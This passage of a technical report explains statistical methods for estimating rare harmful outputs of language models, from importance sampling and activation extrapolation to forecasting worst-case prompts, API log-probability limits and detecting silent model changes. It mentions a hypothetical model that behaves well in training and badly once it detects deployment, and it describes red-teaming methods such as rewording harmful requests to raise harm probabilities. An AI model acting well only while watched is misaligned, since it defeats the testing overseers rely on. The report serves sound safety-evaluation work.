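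Suppose the model gives the target answer only when both parts are unusually high, and each is high in one prompt in 1,000. If the parts are independent, both are high in one prompt in a million. The 65,536 prompts would probably include none where both are high, but they would include about 66 high values of each part. Combining these gives about 4,300 hits among the 4.3 billion artificial activations, or one in a million.

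QLD splits the activations into two uncorrelated parts, but they can still be dependent. If the two high values occur together ten times as often as they would if independent, the estimate is ten times too low. If they never occur together, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is still one in a million. The method also works best when both parts contribute about equally to the answer. If only one part matters, it has no advantage over plain sampling.

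### How the four methods compared

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores zero. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
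| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would nearly always return zero. Importance sampling did best for all three models, and MHIS had the clearest lead on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. But none of the methods is precise, since even the best average losses are close to the loss for an estimate ten times too high.

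The scores also depend on a correction that an auditor couldn't make, because it requires knowing true probabilities. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets.

### Estimating a risk without finding an example

Although activation extrapolation did worse, it could in principle work where importance sampling can't. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that output as zero. But because the outputs look random, a reasonable estimate is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

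A dangerous model might present the same difficulty. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that behaves well in training and badly only after detecting evidence that it has been deployed. Testers may be unable to produce that evidence, even if the model's activations show that it could respond to such evidence.

Extrapolation could also be useful in training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially ordinary adversarial training, because it trains the model on failures developers have found. An estimate based on activations might let them reduce failures they can't find.

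An extrapolated probability is hard to check because it comes without an example of the failure. A prompt found by importance sampling proves that the failure can happen, but an extrapolated probability may come entirely from a false assumption. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy levelled off below that of importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to QLD's assumption that the two parts are independent.

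### Splitting a rare event into likelier stages

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* replaces QLD's recombination with the multilevel splitting described earlier. The splitting takes place among activations, where a program can make small changes that are impossible in text:

1. The program runs 65,536 random prompts and fits a probability distribution to their activations.
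2. It starts with 2,000 activations and scores each by the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit.
3. It keeps the top 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy randomly in many small steps without letting its score fall below the cutoff.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the cutoff reaches zero, where the target becomes the model's top choice. The estimate is the product of the shares that passed each stage.

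If 40% pass each time, a one-in-a-billion event takes about 23 stages.

The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, not under the distribution of prompts. Some of the activations may not correspond to any prompt, and the fit still treats the rescaled coordinates as independent. The estimate also depends heavily on the shape of the fitted distribution's tails. In a check on 12 targets for prompts made of hexadecimal characters, a bell curve gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of the targets, compared with 8% for the heavier-tailed distribution used in the main experiments. An auditor would have to choose between such distributions using data with few extreme values.

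The paper's authors, Parulekar and Liu, also propose a new loss that doesn't require adjusting the estimates first. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, with t running from p to q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α determines whether low or high estimates are penalized more. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low has about the same loss as one ten times too high, and larger values penalize low estimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. A perfect estimate has the lowest loss, so deliberate exaggeration doesn't improve the score. Scoring requires the true probabilities but doesn't change the estimates.

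These are the average losses on the same eight distributions with α = 1.5:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling now ranks last because it often returns zero for the rarest targets, and no correction masks those zeros. The average losses are also high in absolute terms, given that an estimate wrong by a factor of 100 has a loss of about 16. A few very large errors can dominate these averages.

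With α = 2, QLD beats multilevel splitting on all three models because its estimates tend to be too high. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might prefer overestimates, but someone with a limited budget for investigating alarms might not.

Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long per target as QLD, and part of its lead in this comparison depends on the targets with the least reliable ground truth. For a one-in-a-billion target, 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four hits, so the "true" probability has a relative standard error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the fewest hits, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5.

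### ARC's attempt to do without samples

ARC has since moved to simpler networks, where it can prove more. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates the aim with a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling it directly would take about 10¹⁸ attempts. Someone who knew the structure could instead estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in all.

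ARC conjectures that every neural network has an explanation that would let an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does with the same computation. The explanation would be at most a constant factor longer than the network, but it might be a mathematical object that no human could understand. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle, and expects such algorithms to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have a lot of structure.

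*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of one kind of network without running inputs through it. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, alternates between multiplying its activations by weights and applying a fixed function to each result. The algorithm keeps an approximate description of how the activations are distributed and updates it at each layer. The description includes the activations' averages, how they vary together, and corrections for departures from a bell curve.

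The team proved that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough errors, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common activation function.

In a test on rare events, the algorithm estimated probabilities for networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities down to about 1 in 570,000. It beat the alternatives down to nearly 1 in 57 million, although its estimates were less accurate at these lower probabilities.

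These networks are untrained, with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The good guarantees don't extend to trained networks, let alone language models. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random MLPs. ARC says its long-term plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

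A company may care more about the worst prompt its users will send than about the average one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues use a much smaller set of test prompts to estimate how likely that worst prompt is to produce an unwanted behavior. They extrapolate from the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, where a prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that the model shows the behavior in response to it.

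The extrapolation uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums such as the worst flood in a century. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Extending this line gives the highest score to expect among any larger number of prompts.

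This means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same proportion. Suppose the highest probability is about 10⁻¹² among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁹ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a quarter each time, so the forecast is about 10⁻⁶·⁸ for 10,000 prompts, 10⁻⁵·¹ for 100,000 and 10⁻³·⁸ for a million. The worst of a million prompts would then cause the behavior about once in 6,000 attempts, although no test prompt came close to that rate.

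The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the tests did. In one set of experiments, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. The straight line can't predict a kind of failure absent from the test prompts, such as a jailbreak that nobody has tried yet. The forecasts also require future prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

The elicitation probabilities are hard to measure. According to Angell and colleagues, Jones and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by using the probability of one prewritten harmful response. A single model call gives this probability exactly, but the probability doesn't include any other harmful response. Angell and colleagues instead used their own importance-sampling estimates, which cover any response the judge classifies as harmful.

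They first found that a request's wording strongly affects the probability of harm. They had Grok-3 rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them into jailbreaks. One rewrite of the Phi-4 request mentioned earlier raised its estimated harm probability from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. For a request to Qwen2.5-7B, the probability rose from 0.0002 to 0.45.

They then split the 7,725 rewrites at random, using 30% to predict the worst harm probability among the other 70%. If F is the share of prompts with a harm probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

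1 − Fⁿ.

The predictions closely matched the results at different thresholds.

This is an easier test than a real forecast because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first, and a random split of the rewrites puts versions of nearly every request in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, but gives little evidence about new requests. The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, which is not true when they come in families of 25.

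### Realistic prompts and artificial ones

OpenAI's deployment simulation (Williams and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations resembling those it would have after release. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulation's developers acknowledge that direct testing can't measure behaviors that are too rare. By the rule of three, even 100,000 simulated conversations without a failure would leave an upper limit of 3 in 100,000 on the failure rate.

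Eshra and colleagues' own method, RareTrap, can measure rarer events but uses artificial prompts. It draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small model, where each token has its own position. The token nearest each point becomes part of the prompt, so the tokens need not form sentences. RareTrap then applies multilevel splitting to these sets of numbers, keeping the 10% that lead to the most extreme responses at each stage. It needs only the tested model's responses, so it works on models whose internals are secret.

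The team measured how often models write at least 20,000 tokens in response to such prompts, which wastes computation. The table shows some of the results, with prompts built from each model's own embeddings or from those of Qwen3-0.6B:

| Model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B's embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.9% |
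| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

The choice of embeddings changes Nemotron's result by a factor of almost 60 and reverses the order of Nemotron and Mistral. Each column describes a different set of prompts, so neither is the model's true failure rate. Eshra and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

They also tested two commercial models with the Qwen3-0.6B prompts. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting. The Claude run used 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have found only about one response that long in the same number, on average, so splitting helped. The GPT-5.4 run used 1,900 responses, and plain sampling would have found about 25 in that many, enough for a relative error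 of 20%.

The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so the figure for Claude applies to the model and filter together. In four comparisons on open models, RareTrap's average estimates agreed with those from plain sampling. Eshra and colleagues didn't check the method on much rarer events and don't claim that it is accurate for them.

All of these probabilities can change greatly when the distribution of prompts changes. Suppose a model fails only after three particular words, each of which independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in its place in a random prompt, so the failure has a probability of one in a billion. If one user in 10,000 learns and sends the phrase, the rate among users' prompts could rise to 1 in 10,000. Guaranteed bounds have the same problem, since BEAVER's certificate covers only the set of prompts from which its test prompts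 came.

Ideally, an auditor would apply rare-event methods to realistic prompts. Importance sampling over prompts requires the exact probability of each prompt, which nobody knows for real users' prompts. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the prompt distribution with a separate generative model, and Angell and colleagues propose building a model of ordinary users' prompts. A language model trained on real conversations would provide these probabilities, but the estimate would be only as realistic as the model's imitation of users, including the few who send the most dangerous prompts.

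## What an auditor can compute through an API, and for models that reason first

Many of the methods in earlier sections need the model's next-token probabilities after any text the auditor chooses. A company can compute these for its own models, and anyone can for a model with published weights. Outsiders usually reach a commercial model through an API, a service that takes a prompt from their program and sends back a response. The response text alone is enough for plain sampling and a few other methods, such as RareTrap. Some APIs also return log-probabilities for the most probable tokens at each position.

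### What the services return

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a developer can request log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, though the API sometimes returns fewer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove log-probabilities from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". The company's strongest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, don't have that setting, so developers can't get log-probabilities from them. The restriction is older than GPT-6, since users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an error message from the GPT-5 series that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

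Google's documentation and forum posts conflict on whether Gemini models return log-probabilities. Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API* lists an option to return them for 1 to 20 tokens per position and names no model that lacks it. But in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user asked why the option had stopped working, and a reply said that Google had intentionally removed it from Gemini 3 models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users describe losing access from one day to the next. The documentation also covers Gemini 4, but an auditor would have to send a test request to find out whether that model returns log-probabilities.

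*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Each endpoint is one model from one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Many of these served models with published weights, such as Llama and Qwen.

| Model or provider | Most tokens per position |
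|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 20, with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 3 | none, according to the forum reply |
| xAI, 2025 | 8 |
| Azure and Fireworks, 2025 | 5 |
| Other providers that returned any, 2025 | 20 |

Companies have some reason to withhold these numbers. Chauvin and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used them to reconstruct hidden prompts and recover part of a commercial model's weights.

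Access to log-probabilities for even 20 tokens per position is much less useful than full access. OpenAI's API returns them for tokens the model writes, not for text the developer supplies. An auditor can therefore compute the probability of a response the model gave, but can't submit a page of a novel and get its probability from a single call.

Rare tokens are also missing from the list. If the least probable of the 20 tokens has a probability of 0.002, any token outside the list has at most that probability. An auditor can't tell from this upper bound whether a token's probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Wadhwa and colleagues state that BEAVER, which bounds the chance of harm by searching the tree of responses, doesn't apply to models behind an API.

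### Detecting a silent change of model

An auditor's March estimate of a failure rate may be wrong in April if the provider has changed the model. The provider might switch to a compressed version to save money, for example, or fine-tune the model to resist a new jailbreak. In three incidents in 2025, the version of xAI's Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

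Chauvin and colleagues detect such changes from the log-probabilities of a single token:

1. The program sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most probable tokens. It collects ten responses from before a possible change and ten from after it.
2. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the program gives it the lowest log-probability in that list, since the true value can't be higher.
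3. It averages each token's log-probability over the ten earlier responses and over the ten later ones, and takes the difference, ignoring its sign. The test statistic is the mean of these differences over all the tokens.
4. It repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and recomputes the statistic. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a statistic at least as large as the real one.

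Suppose only three tokens appear. Their average log-probabilities are −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before and −0.52, −1.15 and −3.08 after. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08, so the statistic is 0.05. If only 1% of the shuffles reach 0.05, the model has probably changed. If half of them do, the difference is no larger than the usual variation between requests.

The team built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the test can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by fine-tuning it for 1 to 512 steps, adding random noise to its weights, or setting some of the weights to zero. Each fine-tuning step uses one real chatbot conversation. The team altered five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, giving 290 versions. They also mixed the test prompts with random traffic so that the log-probabilities would vary as they do in a real service.

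They compared their test with two others. Model Equality Testing (MET) compares the text of 50-token responses to 25 prompts, and MMLU-ALG compares the model's accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The AUC in the table is the chance that a test of an altered model gives a higher statistic than a test of the original, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Test | AUC | Cost per year at GPT-4.1 prices |
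|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| MMLU-ALG | 0.878 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | $146 |

At one request per prompt every hour, collecting ten responses to a prompt takes ten hours. The one-token test costs about a thousandth as much as MET, and an even smaller fraction of what MMLU-ALG costs. It is less certain that the test is more accurate overall than MMLU-ALG, because the 95% intervals for their AUCs overlap.

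The difference is clearer for small changes. With an AUC of 0.9 as the threshold for detection, the one-token test detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while MMLU-ALG needed about 6% to be removed and MET needed half. The one-token test could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three tests had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices. One LoRA step changed the weights of a small Qwen model about 1/3,000 as much as one ordinary step did.

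Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. Using a stricter rule to avoid false alarms, they found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. All but three were in models with published weights, where users might expect to know exactly what they are getting. They found none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The team could not confirm the changes. They asked four providers about earlier cases; two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

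An auditor who detects a change has reason to repeat the audit, but can't tell from the detection alone what changed or whether the model became more dangerous. Detecting no change is weaker evidence that the model is the same. A company could shorten responses at busy times by making the end token more likely, which might not affect the first token. It could also recognize the prompt "x" and answer it with the old model, although Chauvin and colleagues think getting caught would hurt its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

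Providers can also make the test more expensive or impossible. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. At the prices above, this would raise the annual cost from $0.14 to about $1.70. An auditor can't run the test on GPT-6 Astra and would have to use one that compares text instead.

### Why identical requests give different probabilities

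The log-probabilities a model returns for the same request vary. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly over two weeks, each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. An auditor therefore needs a statistical test to detect a change in the model, because a difference between two responses doesn't prove one.

This comes from rounding, not from random sampling, which happens after the model has computed its probabilities. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Services process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. Successive requests may also go to different types of hardware. Software that does the arithmetic the same way for every batch size can remove the effect of batch size, but only the provider can install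 it.

The variation can even change the text. Google Cloud's documentation says responses can differ slightly at a temperature of zero, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee identical responses when a developer fixes the seed, the number that controls the random draws.

An "exact" probability from an API therefore has no sampling error but some numerical error, which grows with the length of the text. Suppose each token's log-probability has an error of about 0.01. Over 500 tokens, independent errors add up to about 0.01 × √500, or 0.22, which changes the text's probability by a factor of about 1.25. If all the errors went in the same direction, they would total 5, a factor of about 150. A factor of 1.25 rarely matters when an auditor wants to know whether a probability is closer to one in a thousand or one in a million. It can matter near a cutoff, such as the 10% line between risky and safe prompts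 in BEAVER's tests.

For a single token, the numerical error is usually tiny compared with the error of counting samples. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.30 under one model and 0.31 under another, and an auditor wants to tell them apart by counting how often each model produces it. With a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number of samples needed from each model is

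n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 0.01² ≈ 33,000.

The log-probabilities of 0.30 and 0.31 differ by about 0.033. If repeated requests gave values with a standard deviation of 0.03, fewer than 20 requests to each model would be enough for the same significance level and power.

### Summing over reasoning chains

A reasoning model first writes a chain of reasoning, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then an answer. Many different chains can lead to the same answer, so the answer's probability is a sum over all of them:

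P(answer) = Σ_c p(c) × p(answer | c),

where c is a chain. The sum has far too many terms to compute, even if the answer is a single token. An auditor has to sample the chains, but can still use exact probabilities for the answers.

The simplest estimate is the share of sampled chains that end in the answer. If the auditor can see the model's probabilities, a better estimate is the average of p(answer | c) over the sampled chains c. This is the same idea as replacing a hit with its probability when counting phrases, and its variance is never higher than that of counting.

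Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 after half of the chains and 0.1 after the rest. Its overall probability is 0.5, so counting sampled answers has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 per chain. Averaging the probabilities has a variance of only 0.4² = 0.16, because each is 0.4 away from the mean. The difference of 0.09 is the variance from drawing an answer after each chain. Averaging removes it, so the auditor needs 36% fewer chains for the same precision. This adds little computation, because a 5,000-token chain takes 5,000 sequential model calls and scoring a short answer takes one more.

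How much averaging helps depends on whether the randomness in the answer comes from the chain of thought or from sampling the answer after it. If the chain determines the answer, each probability is 0 or 1, so averaging gives the same result as counting. If the chain has no effect on the answer, every chain gives the same probability and one is enough.

The same is true of rare failures. Suppose one chain in 1,000 leads to a harmful answer with probability 0.1, and the others never do. The overall probability is 1 in 10,000. Counting takes about a million chains to reach a relative error of 10%, and averaging takes about 100,000. But if one chain in 10,000 always leads to a harmful answer and the others never do, averaging takes as many chains as counting. As with rare phrases, a small sample can also miss the few chains that lead to harmful answers.

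An event such as "the answer is harmful" covers many possible answers, so its exact probability after a given chain is usually impractical to compute too. The auditor can compute bounds for each chain and average them, or draw several answers from each chain. With m answers per chain, the variance in the first example is 0.16 + 0.09/m. Four answers reduce it to about 0.18, and if each answer has 50 tokens, the three extra answers add only 150 tokens to a chain of 5,000. Both options require the auditor to restart the model from the end of a given chain, so if the company keeps the chains private, an outsider can only sample complete responses and count how often the event occurs.

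### Safe reasoning followed by a risky answer

People often judge a reasoning model's safety by reading its chains of thought, assuming that the answer will follow from the reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues tested this assumption on two open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They took ten prompts from each of their toxicity and secure-code tasks and sampled 50 chains per prompt. For each chain, they used BEAVER to bound the probability of a harmful answer, considering up to 32 tokens of the answer. As before, a result is risky if the lower bound on the probability of harm is above 10%.

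They counted a toxicity chain as safe if its last three paragraphs contained a refusal. They counted a secure-code chain as safe if its last code block passed the same automatic check for insecure patterns that they used on the answers.

| Model | Task | Safe chains | Followed by a risky answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
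| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Secure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Secure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

On toxicity, whether the chain of thought contained a refusal predicted the answer well. For both models, more than half of the answers that followed a chain without a refusal were risky.

In the secure-code cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the code in the chain passed the check only because it stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure. The answer included that line. These cases don't show a model switching from safe code to insecure code, as the figures seem to suggest, but someone who read only the chain would still have missed the risk.

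The percentages are also minimums, because BEAVER left some of the answers after safe chains undecided. Refusals were especially hard to certify as safe because they have many possible wordings, each with a low probability. Of the 301 Qwen chains that ended in a decision to refuse, only one led to an answer that BEAVER certified as safe. Each task had only ten prompts, so the percentages could be quite different on another set of prompts.

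The outcome often depended on which chain the model wrote. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten secure-code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, and so were seven of the ten toxicity prompts. For the Qwen model, this happened with five secure-code prompts and no toxicity prompts. Two auditors who each sample one chain per prompt could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

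Wadhwa and colleagues report verdicts for individual chains, not the models' overall probability of harm. For the Qwen model on secure code, 365 of the 500 chains led to risky answers and 135 to safe ones. Each verdict only places a chain's probability of harm above or below 10%, so the average over these chains could be anywhere from about 7% to 76%. Averaging BEAVER's numerical bounds would give a much narrower range.

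### Reading an answer from its first token

The one-token test for model changes works with any token because it only has to detect a difference. An auditor who wants the probability of a particular answer can't always read it from the first token. The first token's probability is the probability that the response starts with that token, which may be a different event from choosing that answer. Miller's recommendation for multiple-choice tests, described earlier, uses the first token's probability as the answer's probability for models that answer with a single letter.

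Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and a model begins its response as follows:

| First token | Probability | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | nothing, so the answer is A |
| B | 0.03 | nothing, so the answer is B |
| The | 0.72 | "answer is B" 90% of the time, "answer is A" 10% |
| I | 0.20 | a refusal |

If the auditor takes the exact log-probabilities of only the two letters and rescales the probabilities to add up to one, A gets 62.5%. But in full responses, the model chooses A with a probability of 0.05 + 0.72 × 0.1, or about 12%, and B with a probability of about 68%. It refuses in the other 20%, which the rescaled figures leave out.

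The gap depends on how much probability the letters have before rescaling. Here they have only 8%, so the auditor can see that most responses begin some other way. If the letters had 99% and the response always ended there, the first-token figures would be within about one percentage point of the truth. Adding "The answer is" to the start of the response would force the model to pick a letter, but it would also remove the refusals. Sampling a small number of full responses is a useful check, since 100 samples would easily distinguish 12% from 62.5%.

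The gap can be larger for models that reason first, because the answer's first token comes only after the whole chain of reasoning. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, reasons at a medium level by default but returns log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off. An auditor can therefore get the exact probability of an answer's first token only when the model doesn't reason first. Users who keep the default setting may get a different answer.
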